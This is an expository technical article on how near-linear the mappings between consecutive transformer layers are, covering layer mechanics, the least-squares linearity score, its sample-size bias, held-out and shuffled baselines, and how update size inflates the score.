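# Near-linearity of the mappings between consecutive transformer layers: how it is measured, what it depends on, and what follows from it

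## What passes between transformer layers, and what it means for the mapping to be linear

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It turns each token of a text (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers that share one design, and predicts the next token from the last layer's output. Every layer contains nonlinear operations, because without them the computation on each token would collapse into a single matrix multiplication. Yet *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) reports that the matrix that best turns the lists entering a layer into the lists leaving it gives a match of about 0.99, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

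It is easy to conclude too much from that number. What it implies about a language model depends on exactly what a layer computes and what "linear" means.

### One token through one layer

A token's hidden state is the vector that represents it at a given depth of the network. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test bed, has twelve layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers. The first hidden state comes from a learned table with one row per vocabulary item. Every layer then performs the same steps, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail.

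The layer first normalises a copy of the vector. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean μ of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then scales and shifts each coordinate by learned constants γ and β:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(z) = \frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Llama 2, among others, uses a simpler variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

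Next comes attention, the only step in which information moves from one token to another. An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel, twelve of them in GPT-2 small. For the token at position *i*, a head computes a score against every position *j* up to and including *i*. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is a weighted sum of the normalised vectors *x* at those positions, each multiplied by a learned matrix:

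$$\mathrm{head}(i)=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}$$

The layer adds the outputs of all heads to the hidden state it started from. It normalises the result and feeds it to the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network), which handles each token separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by one matrix, which expands it to 3,072 numbers in GPT-2 small, applies an activation function to each number on its own, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones almost to zero. The layer adds this result as well. With *h* for the hidden state that enters the layer and *h′* for the one that leaves it:

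$$h^{\mathrm{mid}}_i = h_i+\mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_1),\dots,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i)\big),\qquad h'_i = h^{\mathrm{mid}}_i+\mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h^{\mathrm{mid}}_i)\big)$$

Both lines have the same form, so the whole layer does too: output = input + update. The skip connection is the path that copies the input unchanged into the output. Some authors use "update" for what a single sublayer adds, and others for what the whole layer adds in total (*Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (2026) allows both). Measuring one does not measure the other. Here, "update" means what the whole layer adds.

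Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running total its now usual name, the residual stream. They describe it as the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. It does no processing itself, but early layers use it to pass information to later ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. They also wrote that the stream has a "deeply linear structure". This refers to the addition and does not imply that each layer's output is a linear function of its input.

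Details vary between models. The Pythia models compute attention and the MLP side by side from the same input instead of one after the other, which still fits output = input + update. A few recent designs do not quite fit it. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, widens the residual stream into several parallel copies and updates them by

$$X_{l+1}=B_lX_l+C_l\,\mathcal{F}_l(A_lX_l)$$

where the matrix *B* mixes the copies before the layer's result goes in. Its entries are non-negative and its rows and columns each sum to one, so it can only average the copies, never amplify them. But the model computes *B* partly from the current state, so even the part that the layer carries over is no longer a plain copy. The 0.99 comes from models with the plain skip connection, and it would take a new measurement to say anything about this design.

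### Linear maps and least-squares fits

A function *f* from vectors to vectors is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(cx) = c·f(x) for all vectors *x* and *y* and every number *c*. Equivalently, *f* multiplies its input by one fixed matrix. For example, the function that sends (a, b) to (2a + b, b) is linear. It sends (1, 0) to (2, 0) and (−1, 0) to (−2, 0), so the outputs sum to zero, as the inputs do. The absolute value, which sends (a, b) to (|a|, |b|), is not linear, because it sends both of those inputs to (1, 0) and the outputs sum to (2, 0). A linear map plus a constant vector is called affine. Much of the literature calls both kinds of map linear, and subtracting the averages from the data before fitting removes the need for the constant.

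Several steps of a transformer layer fail this test. If the vector entering a normalisation step doubles, its standard deviation σ also doubles and the output does not change, whereas a linear map would double its output. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) names this insensitivity to scale as a limit on its own linear approximations. Normalisation would be affine if σ were constant, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, but σ differs from token to token. Softmax is nonlinear because of the exponential. Attention also uses the hidden states both to set the weights and as the vectors it averages, so they multiply each other. (If the weights are held fixed, a head is linear in its normalised inputs, which Elhage and colleagues use heavily.) The activation function bends near zero, much like the absolute value.

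A matrix applied to one token's hidden state can also fail to reproduce a layer's output because attention draws on all the earlier tokens, while the matrix has only that one state as input. If two tokens in different texts had the same hidden state, attention would generally add different vectors to them, because the preceding tokens differ, but the matrix would give the same output for both. The error of a per-token fit therefore reflects some mixture of nonlinearity and missing information from elsewhere in the text, and the size of the error alone is not enough to separate the two.

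So no layer is exactly linear, and the useful question is how close it comes. The standard tool is a least-squares fit. Run some text through the model, record each token's hidden state before the layer (*x*) and after it (*y*), and choose the matrix *A* that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

$$\min_A \sum_i \lVert x_iA-y_i\rVert^2$$

Linear algebra gives the best-fitting linear map directly, without gradient training. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted the MLP in GPT-2's second layer both ways. The exact solution explained 95% of the variance of the MLP's output, while a linear layer explained about 25% after 3,000 steps of gradient training. A reader could mistake the trained layer's poor fit for nonlinearity in the MLP.

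A function can look more linear than it is, depending on which inputs are used for the fit. The absolute value, now applied to single numbers, shows this. On the inputs 1 to 9, a straight line fits it perfectly. On −2, −1, 1 and 2, the best straight line is flat and explains none of the variance. On 1 to 9 together with −1, the best line explains about 97% of the variance, which looks like near-linearity, yet at −1 it predicts roughly −0.2 where the true value is 1. The fit still scores well because only one input shows the bend, and the error there is small compared with the total variance.

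It also matters whether one matrix is fitted to all inputs or a separate one to each neighbourhood of inputs. The absolute value function is exactly linear on each side of zero, with slope 1 on the right and −1 on the left, so a separate slope for each neighbourhood would fit it almost everywhere. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) fits a separate map to the nearest neighbours of each selected hidden state. Yoo calls the resulting function "globally nonlinear" because the matrix changes with the input. A good local fit is weak evidence that a single matrix would do, since any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. The 0.99 result is stronger evidence because it uses one matrix per layer for every token in the sample.

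### The finding, and three claims that it invites

Razzhigaev and colleagues released their paper as a preprint in May 2024 and published it at ACL that August. They tested decoders, the models that generate text from left to right, from families including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM, and found linearity scores close to 1 in all of them. They call the property exclusive to decoders, but their evidence doesn't establish this because, as they acknowledge in their limitations section, they looked mainly at decoders.

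The result surprised people because the nonlinear steps were thought to be essential to what a layer computes. If one matrix reproduces a layer almost perfectly, then either the layer does very little or its nonlinearity matters less than people thought. The researchers leaned towards the second explanation, writing that transformers "may be more linear than previously assumed". The press picked up the result quickly. Synced's *Unveiling the Secret Linearity of Transformers* (25 May 2024) reported a nearly perfect linear relationship between sequential layers.

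A headline like that can stand for at least three different claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The most modest claim is that, on sampled text, one linear map fits the hidden states of two adjacent layers. Razzhigaev and colleagues measured this, and it is well supported for the models they tested. It is less remarkable than it sounds, because the skip connection copies each layer's input into its output. If the update is small relative to that copy, the identity matrix already fits well, and Razzhigaev and colleagues give the small size of the updates as part of the explanation. The modest claim is enough for some purposes. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites it as a reason to treat each step between layers as approximately linear, and then fits a separate linear operator to the hidden states of each topic, which is a weaker requirement than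 one matrix for all text.

A stronger claim is that the update itself is a linear function of the layer's input. Measured linearity is lower here because the copy of the input no longer raises the score. Razzhigaev and colleagues saw linearity drop markedly once they subtracted the input from the output. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) fitted linear maps to the feed-forward contribution in BERT, a bidirectional encoder, and the maps left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained. Whipp's survey of three small models found no typical value. In GPT-2, a linear map explains 99.6% of the variance of the MLP's output in the third layer and 22% in the ninth. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function as GPT-2, yet the figure for its second MLP is 45%, compared with 95% in GPT-2, so the difference must come from training rather than architecture. These figures cover only the MLP,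 which receives an already normalised vector and takes no input from other tokens, so they leave out two of the difficulties described above.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measures how linear a whole layer's update is, in a model of GPT-2's size that Oskin trained himself. A fixed linear map accounts for 74% of the update in the median layer, but this figure is a square root. Squaring it gives about 0.55, which is comparable with a share of variance. Even that is generous, because the measure credits the map for predicting the right direction, whatever length it predicts. Roughly half of the update in that model is therefore linear, far below 0.99.

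The strongest claim, that the whole network is linear from the first hidden state to the last, does not follow from each layer being nearly linear. It would follow if every layer were exactly linear, because a product of matrices is a matrix. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that seemingly linear blocks can combine into something nonlinear.

Linear maps that act on one token at a time, as the fitted ones do, cannot fully reproduce a competent language model. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which goes straight from a token's embedding to a prediction. It has no access to earlier tokens, so the best it can do is learn which words tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". Adding a matrix for each layer between the embedding and the prediction still gives a function of the current token alone (apart from its position, in models that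 encode position in the embedding), so the result can do no better than such word pairs. GPT-2 does better, so everything it gets from context must come through what the fitted maps leave out, even if that is only about 1% of the variance at each layer.

Linear behaviour over many layers occurs in narrower settings. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* considers sentences such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". It uses one affine map to approximate the computation from the subject's hidden state at an intermediate layer to the final hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Each relation, such as the one between musicians and their instruments, needs its own map.

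## Computing a linearity score for two adjacent layers

The sum of squared errors from a least-squares fit grows with the number of tokens and with the magnitude of the hidden states, which differs from layer to layer, so it is unsuitable for comparing layers. Razzhigaev and colleagues convert it into a score between 0 and 1. This score still depends on how many tokens go into the fit. With too few, it is generally 1 for any layer of any model, and even for random numbers.

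### From a text to one number

The hidden states recorded from a calibration text (the sample used for the fit) form two matrices, *X* for the states that enter the layer and *Y* for those that leave it. Both have *n* rows, one per token in the text, and *d* columns, one per coordinate of the hidden state. GPT-2 small has *d* = 768 and Mistral-7B has *d* = 4,096.

The next step is to centre both matrices by subtracting from each column its average over the tokens. Without centring, a fit can score well just by getting the average right. Suppose a coordinate takes the values 9, 10 and 11 on three tokens. Predicting 10 every time leaves a squared error of 2 out of a total of 302, so it accounts for 99.3% of the squared size without capturing any of the differences between tokens. After centring, the values are −1, 0 and 1, and predicting their average accounts for none of the squared size.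 Published "explained variance" scores don't always involve centring. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), for example, uses the term for a share of the uncentred squared norm, and leaves out a few tokens with enormous norms that would otherwise dominate it.

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing each centred matrix by its own Frobenius norm gives X̃ and Ỹ, which both have a total squared size of 1. The linearity score is then

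$$\text{score}=1-\min_{A}\lVert \tilde X A-\tilde Y\rVert_F^2$$

where *A* ranges over all *d* × *d* matrices. A matrix of zeros would leave an error of exactly 1, and the best matrix can do no worse, so the score never falls below 0. It reaches 1 when some matrix reproduces *Y* exactly.

This is the R² of ordinary regression, slightly disguised. Dividing *X* by a number has no effect on the result, because *A* can grow by the same factor. Dividing *Y* by its norm divides the squared error by the squared norm. With *B* for the matrix that fits the centred but undivided data:

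$$\text{score}=1-\frac{\min_B\lVert XB-Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}$$

The fraction is the unexplained variance divided by the total variance, with all coordinates pooled. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) described the same quantity for comparing the representations in two networks, and said they knew of nobody who had used linear regression for this.

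Pooling weights each coordinate's R² by its variance. If one coordinate has a variance of 99 and the fit explains all of it, while another has a variance of 1 and the fit explains none, the score is 0.99, although the unweighted average of the two R² values is 0.5. Squaring also makes the errors look small. A score of 0.99 leaves 1% of the squared size unexplained, so a typical error vector is about a tenth (√0.01) as long as a typical centred hidden state.

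The score measures how well a linear map predicts the output from the input, and swapping the two can change it. A layer can therefore score 1 even if it discards part of its input. For example, suppose a layer sends (a, b) to (a, 0), and the two input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The score is 1 because the map is linear, but predicting the input from the output scores 0.5 because the layer has erased *b*, which accounts for half the input's variance.

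### Rotations and general linear maps

Razzhigaev and colleagues describe their score as a generalisation of Procrustes similarity, an older measure of whether two clouds of points have the same shape. Procrustes similarity allows only orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the cloud, while the linearity score allows any matrix, including ones that stretch some directions and flatten others.

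A four-point example shows the difference between allowing any matrix and allowing only orthogonal ones. Let *X* consist of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Rotating the plane by 90 degrees and then tripling the vertical coordinate sends (a, b) to (−b, 3a), so the outputs are (0, 3), (0, −3), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). A single matrix performs this mapping, so the linearity score is 1. A rotation can match the directions but not the lengths. After normalisation, all four inputs have length 0.5, while the outputs have lengths 0.67, 0.67, 0.22 and 0.22. The total squared error is 0.21, so the same formula restricted to orthogonal matrices gives 0.79.

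Even the orthogonal version has no single definition. The Python library nidl has a function that returns the R² of the best rotation without any rescaling, which is 0.6 for these four points. Another nidl function, "procrustes_similarity", allows one overall scale factor and returns a cosine instead of a share of variance, which would be 0.89 here. So the same data can score 0.6, 0.79, 0.89 or 1, and three of these could be called Procrustes scores.

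The original paper's abstract calls the 0.99 a "Procrustes similarity score", as does the abstract of the conference version by Razzhigaev and colleagues. A reader who knows the older Procrustes measure could conclude that a layer merely rotates the hidden states, which would be a much stronger finding because rotations preserve all distances between tokens. The definition in the body of the paper supports only the weaker finding that a layer is close to a linear map. For any given data, the same formula gives a score at least as high with all linear maps allowed as with rotations alone, because every rotation is a linear map.

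Kornblith and colleagues argue against using measures this permissive to compare two networks. Networks that start from different random weights end up with similar dominant directions, so the relative size of directions is meaningful, and a measure that allows arbitrary stretching discards it. Their objection hardly applies to the question of whether a matrix could replace a layer, because the matrix can do the stretching itself and there is no reason to count that as an error.

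### What the original measurements found

Razzhigaev and colleagues plotted each model's scores against relative depth (layer number divided by the total number of layers). The curves all run close to 1, but no table lists the value for each model. The 0.99 is therefore best read as the general level, and is not precise enough to show, for example, whether OPT is more linear than BLOOM.

The preprint does not give the number of tokens or the calibration text used for these curves, though it names TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, as the text for fitting replacement layers in a later pruning experiment. Nor does it mention a held-out split, meaning text used for scoring but not for fitting. The formula itself contains no such split, because the matrix is fitted and scored on the same *X* and *Y*.

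*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, fits the same kind of matrix to models including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, and uses it to measure errors token by token. It also doesn't state how many tokens went into the fit. Its demo accepts any text and graphs the average linearity of each layer. If the demo fitted the matrix to that text alone, a prompt of a few hundred tokens would yield a score of essentially 1 for almost every layer. The code is public, and the Python Package Index lists it under the name *LLM-Microscope* as the official implementation of the 2024 paper's functions, but the one-line description there doesn't include the settings for the published curves.

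### How unrelated data can get a high score

A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the underlying relationship is linear. The same problem arises in higher dimensions, where a linear map can perfectly fit more points than intuition suggests.

Consider a single coordinate of *Y* as a list of *n* numbers, one per token. Centring makes them sum to zero, which leaves *n* − 1 dimensions in which the list can vary. The fitted values must be a weighted sum of the *d* columns of *X*, so they lie in a *d*-dimensional part of that space. If *X* and *Y* are unrelated, the list has no reason to favour that part over any other. On average, each dimension holds an equal share of its squared length, and the fit captures

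$$\text{expected score for unrelated data}=\frac{d}{n-1}$$

This average is exact for any distribution of the numbers if the rows of *X* are paired with the rows of *Y* at random and no column of *X* is a linear combination of the others. For 1,000 vectors of 10 coordinates, it is about 0.01, which is harmless. For 8,193 tokens of 4,096 coordinates, it is 0.5, so on average half of the variance in pure noise would appear to be linearly predictable.

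| Tokens in the fit | Expected score, 768 coordinates | Expected score, 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.004 |

When *n* is at most *d* + 1, the fit is generally perfect whatever the data, because the columns of *X* then span every dimension in which *Y* could vary. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that when a representation has at least as many coordinates as there are examples, any similarity measure unchanged by invertible linear transformations gives the same result for every such representation, which for the linearity score is 1.

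Restricting the map to a rotation only partly solves this problem. Kornblith and colleagues point out that measures based on orthogonal transformations stay well defined with few examples, and a rotation's score need not reach 1. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that Procrustes measures also have a positive baseline of the order of *d*/*n* for unrelated data. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a similar weakness in CKA, the alternative that Kornblith and colleagues proposed. The baseline also distorts comparisons between models, since a model can look more linear merely because it is wider. With 10,000 tokens, the baseline is 0.41 for a model of width 4,096 and 0.08 for one of width 768.

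The distortion is milder for real layers, whose outputs are related to their inputs. If the part of *Y* that no linear map can predict behaves like independent noise, fitting and scoring on the same tokens multiplies the unexplained share by 1 − d/(n − 1). With n = 8,193 tokens and d = 4,096 coordinates, the unexplained share halves, so a layer whose true score is 0.98 appears to score 0.99. This 0.01 difference matters because any nonlinearity would show up in the unexplained share, which is now half its true size.

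The original results rule out the worst case for the 0.99 score, in which *n* is at or below *d* + 1 and a matrix can fit any target perfectly. It would then fit the update on its own perfectly too, but Razzhigaev and colleagues found a clearly lower score once they subtracted the input.

One of their fine-tuning results gives a rough bound on the effect of overfitting. Fine-tuning OPT-1.3B on a question-answering task raised its score for the update alone by 0.38. Since a score cannot exceed 1, the score before fine-tuning was at most 0.62, so *d*/(*n* − 1) cannot have been much above 0.62 in that measurement. If the headline curves come from samples of similar size relative to *d*, overfitting shrank the unexplained share to no less than 0.38 of its true value, and an apparent 0.99 would correspond to a true score of at least about 0.97. Overfitting could have raised the published score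 somewhat, but it is very unlikely to explain why the score is so high.

### MLLM-Microscope: fewer text tokens than coordinates

The danger is greater when samples are small. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) applied the method to multimodal models, which process images as well as text. These models convert an image into a series of vectors, called image tokens, that have the same width as the text vectors and pass through the same layers. The paper compared LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, two 32-layer models built on Mistral-7B. LLaVA-NeXT feeds image features in through a small connecting network, while OmniFusion first processes them with a more elaborate transformer-based adapter.

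Mussabayev and Mussabayev used 16 random examples from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, which gave 1,563 text tokens and 21,964 image tokens, each with 4,096 coordinates. They fitted text and image tokens separately at every layer and found the mappings almost perfectly linear for both types of token in both LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion. The scores for image tokens declined slightly with depth in LLaVA-NeXT but held steady in OmniFusion. The curve for text tokens was smooth in LLaVA-NeXT and jagged in OmniFusion.

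The result for text tokens is uninformative. With 1,563 tokens and 4,096 coordinates, least squares can match any output, so the score would still be 1 if the output rows were shuffled at random. The exception is tokens with identical hidden states, such as two occurrences of one word before the first layer, because a matrix cannot map equal inputs to different outputs. In later layers, context has made the states differ, so a jagged curve there cannot reflect nonlinearity. It probably comes from rounding, since the models ran in half precision and solvers often discard directions with very little variance.

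LLaVA's developers had trained it on ScienceQA, so Mussabayev and Mussabayev took their examples from the dataset's test split to use data that the models had not seen. This separates the examples from the language model's training data, but it does not separate the tokens used to determine the matrix from the tokens used to score it.

The image results are more reliable. For 21,964 tokens, the expected score of unrelated data is 0.19, or 0.37 if that count is split equally between the two models (the wording allows either reading). Scores near 1 are far above both. This baseline cannot explain the decline with depth in LLaVA-NeXT, because the number of tokens and the width are the same at every layer. However, the decline is slight and based on 16 examples, and tokens from the same picture tend to resemble one another, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Comparing the two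 models' overall levels is riskier, since LLaVA-NeXT uses more tokens per image and would have the lower baseline. Comparing images with text is pointless because the score for text is 1 by construction.

The paper's further claim, that the updates are highly linear too, runs into a different difficulty. Its formula for the score without the skip connection is

$$1-\min_A\lVert \tilde X A-(\tilde Y-\tilde X)\rVert_F^2$$

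As printed, this formula fits *A* to the update Ỹ − X̃ but gives the same score as the ordinary formula for all data. *A* can be any matrix, so it can be written as *B* − *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Then X̃A − (Ỹ − X̃) = X̃B − Ỹ, and the minimum over *B* is the one in the ordinary score. Measuring the update separately requires dividing the error by the squared size of the update, which is usually much smaller than that of the output. Unless the code does something that the formula leaves out, the paper contains no evidence about the updates.

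These objections don't apply to two other measurements in the paper, because neither involves a fitted matrix. Intrinsic dimension estimates in how many independent ways the hidden states vary locally, using the distances from each token to its two nearest neighbours. For text, it fell steeply over the first few layers and settled around 20. For images, it stayed higher in OmniFusion than in LLaVA-NeXT. Anisotropy is the share of the total variance that lies along the single strongest direction. For image tokens, it was low throughout OmniFusion, while in LLaVA-NeXT it rose towards the middle layers and then fell.

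An intrinsic dimension of 20 does not make the text result reliable, even though 1,563 tokens are plenty for 20 dimensions. A cloud of points can be locally 20-dimensional and still curve through thousands of directions, and unrestricted least squares can use all of them, even those along which the data vary very little.

### Correcting for sample size

The easiest remedy is to use more text. A million tokens lower the baseline to 0.004 even at a width of 4,096. This takes little memory because the fit does not require all the hidden states at once, only running totals of XᵀX and XᵀY, each a *d* × *d* matrix, together with the column averages and the squared size of *Y*.

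To test the fit directly, one can fit the matrix on some documents and compute the R² on others, subtracting the fitting sample's averages from both sets. This held-out score can be negative, which means the matrix predicts worse than the average does. For unrelated, normally distributed data with 8,193 tokens and 4,096 coordinates, the score is about 0.5 on the fitting sample and about −1 on held-out data, much worse than predicting the average every time. In the earlier example of a layer with a true score of 0.98, the fitting sample gives 0.99 and held-out text about 0.96. The held-out score is too low because the matrix is imprecise, so the true score lies between the two, and they converge as the sample grows.

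The data should be split into fitting and test sets by whole document or picture. If neighbouring tokens are divided between the sets, the test tokens share most of their context with the fitting tokens, which makes the test too easy. A score on held-out children's stories is also weak evidence about linearity on computer code, so the calibration text should be reported with the score.

Where more text is not available, ridge regression can make the fit steadier. It adds a penalty λ on the squared size of the matrix:

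$$\min_A\;\lVert XA-Y\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert A\rVert_F^2$$

In a direction where the squared size of the data is σ², the ridge penalty multiplies the ordinary least-squares coefficient by σ²/(σ² + λ). Coefficients hardly change in directions with a lot of variance, but shrink towards zero in directions with very little, where the fit mostly picks up noise. Choosing λ and computing the final score both require held-out data, preferably a separate set for each. Ridge regression gives a usable matrix even with fewer tokens than coordinates, so it could have produced an informative result for the 1,563 text tokens.

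Gröger and colleagues recommend comparing the score with a shuffled-pairs baseline. One keeps *X* as it is, puts the rows of *Y* in random order, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. A high quantile of the shuffled scores, τ, becomes the new zero. Real scores at or below τ count as 0, and the rest are rescaled so that the maximum stays at 1. The simplest such rescaling is

$$\frac{\text{score}-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

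With τ near 0.5, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.98, which is the true value in the example above. Replacing τ with the average baseline *d*/(*n* − 1) gives the "adjusted R²" of statistics textbooks. When *n* is at most *d* + 1, every shuffled score is generally also 1, so shuffling reveals the problem but can't correct the score, because the expression becomes zero divided by zero.

The correction can change published conclusions. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that the representations of different neural networks become more alike as the networks grow. Gröger and colleagues found that, after the correction, the apparent convergence largely disappeared from measures of global similarity, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since adopted the same kind of baseline.

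For adjacent layers, however, a baseline of shuffled pairs is easy to beat, because shuffling removes any relationship between the two layers and the skip connection alone guarantees one. A layer with a small but thoroughly nonlinear update would still beat this baseline by a wide margin, even on held-out text and with a million tokens.

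## Separating a layer's own contribution from the part the skip connection copies

The identity matrix, which predicts that the layer changes nothing, is a stricter baseline than shuffled pairs. Its error equals the layer's update, so it scores close to 1 when the update is small. A linearity score of 0.99 may therefore mean that a matrix can predict the update, or only that the update is small. Telling these apart requires measuring the size of the update and a few lines of algebra.

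### One error divided by two totals

Let *X* and *Y* again hold the centred hidden states before and after the layer, and let *U* = *Y* − *X* be the centred update. One can fit a matrix *B* to the output or a matrix *C* to the update:

$$\min_B\lVert XB-Y\rVert_F^2\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min_C\lVert XC-U\rVert_F^2$$

Substituting *Y* − *X* for *U* in the second expression gives *XC* − *Y* + *X*, which equals *X*(*C* + *I*) − *Y*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Since *C* can be any matrix, so can *C* + *I*. Both fits therefore allow the same predictions of *Y* and have the same smallest error, *E*. The best matrix for the update is the best matrix for the output minus the identity.

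The two scores differ only in the total that divides *E*. The linearity score compares *E* with the squared size of the output, and update linearity compares it with the squared size of the update:

$$1-\text{score}=\frac{E}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2},\qquad 1-\text{update linearity}=\frac{E}{\lVert U\rVert_F^2}$$

The update share is the squared size of the update divided by that of the output, ‖U‖²/‖Y‖². It links the two:

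$$1-\text{score}=(1-\text{update linearity})\times\text{update share}$$

This relation is exact, and it also holds on held-out text if the share is computed on that text too. It does not hold under ridge regression, because the penalty pulls *B* towards zero when the target is the output but towards the identity when the target is the update.

For a score of 0.99, the product on the right must be 0.01, and very different layers satisfy that:

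| Update share | Length of the update relative to the output | Update linearity if the score is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.995 |

The top row shows the extreme case, in which a layer that added only random noise, about a tenth as long as its output, would score 0.99 even though no matrix could predict any of the noise. A layer like the median one in Oskin's model, with roughly 0.55 of its update linear, would reach 0.99 at a share of 0.022, where the update is about 15% as long as the output. At a share of 0.5, a score of 0.99 would be striking, because a matrix would have to predict 98% of a large update.

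A score of 0.99 limits how much error replacing the layer with a matrix would add to the next hidden state. But we can't tell from the score alone whether the matrix misses a small part of what the layer computes or all of it.

Solving the relation for update linearity gives an expression that has the same form as the correction for shuffled pairs:

$$\text{update linearity}=\frac{\text{score}-\tau}{1-\tau},\qquad \tau=1-\text{update share}$$

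Here τ is the score of the identity matrix, which amounts to predicting that the layer does nothing. Update linearity is the fraction of the gap between that score and a perfect score that a linear map closes. R² values are hard to interpret without knowing whether the map was fitted to the layer's output or to its update. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) gives values for whole layers of Mistral 7B that run from 0.17 in the first layer to 0.93 in the last, and these would mean very different things for the two targets.

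### How large the updates are

Razzhigaev and colleagues published evidence on both factors. They plotted the norm of each layer's contribution against the norm of the resulting residual stream and called the contribution "remarkably low". They also noted that a token's hidden states at adjacent layers point in nearly the same direction. When a layer's update is small and only partly linear, the relation predicts the drop in linearity that Razzhigaev and colleagues saw after subtracting the layer's input from its output.

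Their abstract, though, gives the low norm as the reason why linearity drops once the input is gone. That can't be right as it stands. If every update became ten times shorter, update linearity would stay exactly where it was, because the error and the total would shrink together. The low norm explains why the ordinary score is high *in spite of* a less linear update. (The paper's vocabulary doesn't help. It uses "main stream" in one section for embeddings without the copied input, and in the next for embeddings that include it.)

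The two scores together determine the size of the update, because the update share is the unexplained part of the output divided by the unexplained part of the update. Overfitting doesn't change this ratio, because *E* appears in both. According to the fine-tuning results, OPT-1.3B's update linearity was at most 0.62 before fine-tuning. If its ordinary score is 0.99, the update share is at most 0.01/0.38, or about 0.026, so a typical update would be no more than about 16% as long as the output. This estimate is rough because it combines a general level for many models with a measurement on one task. But it places OPT-1.3B near the top of the table, where the output can score 0.99 even if the update is far from linear.

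Other researchers have measured update sizes directly, usually as the length of the update divided by the length of the layer's input. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) does this for models from the Qwen, Phi, Llama, GPT-2 and Pythia families and describes the first few and the final layers as contributing much more than the middle layers. Even if all layers had equally linear updates, the middle ones would therefore get the highest linearity scores. A lower score at either end of a network doesn't by itself show that those layers are more nonlinear.

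Turning such a length ratio into an update share requires the angle between the update and the input. With *r* for the ratio and *c* for the cosine of the angle, both computed on centred data pooled over tokens:

$$\text{update share}=\frac{r^2}{1+r^2+2rc}$$

For *r* = 0.2, the share rises only from 0.03 to 0.05 as the cosine falls from 0.5 to −0.5. For an update as long as the input, it rises from 0.33 to 1 over the same range. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) plots both quantities for Llama 3.1 70B and finds that the cosine changes abruptly around the middle of the network. The angle therefore can't be treated as a constant, especially in layers with large updates.

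Centring can matter more than the angle. Suppose half the hidden states are (100, 1) and half are (100, −1), and the layer adds (0, 1) or (0, −1) at random. Each update is 1% as long as its input. But subtracting the averages removes the 100, which leaves the update as large as the input, so the share is 0.5. The linearity score is also 0.5, far lower than we would expect from the 1% ratio. The opposite happens when a layer adds the same long vector to every token: the length ratio is large and the share is zero. Plots of raw norms are good evidence that updates are small, but they don't measure the share.

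The size of an update relative to its input also depends on the length of the residual stream, which has little to do with the layer's own computation. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that a layer that normalises its input is largely insensitive to this length, but the effect of what it adds depends heavily on it. For example, if no matrix can predict a layer's updates and they are half as long as its inputs, the share is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and the score is 0.8. If every incoming hidden state becomes ten times longer, normalisation removes the factor of ten and the layer adds the same vectors as before. The share then drops to 0.0025 and the score rises to 0.9975, even though the layer's computation is no more linear than it was.

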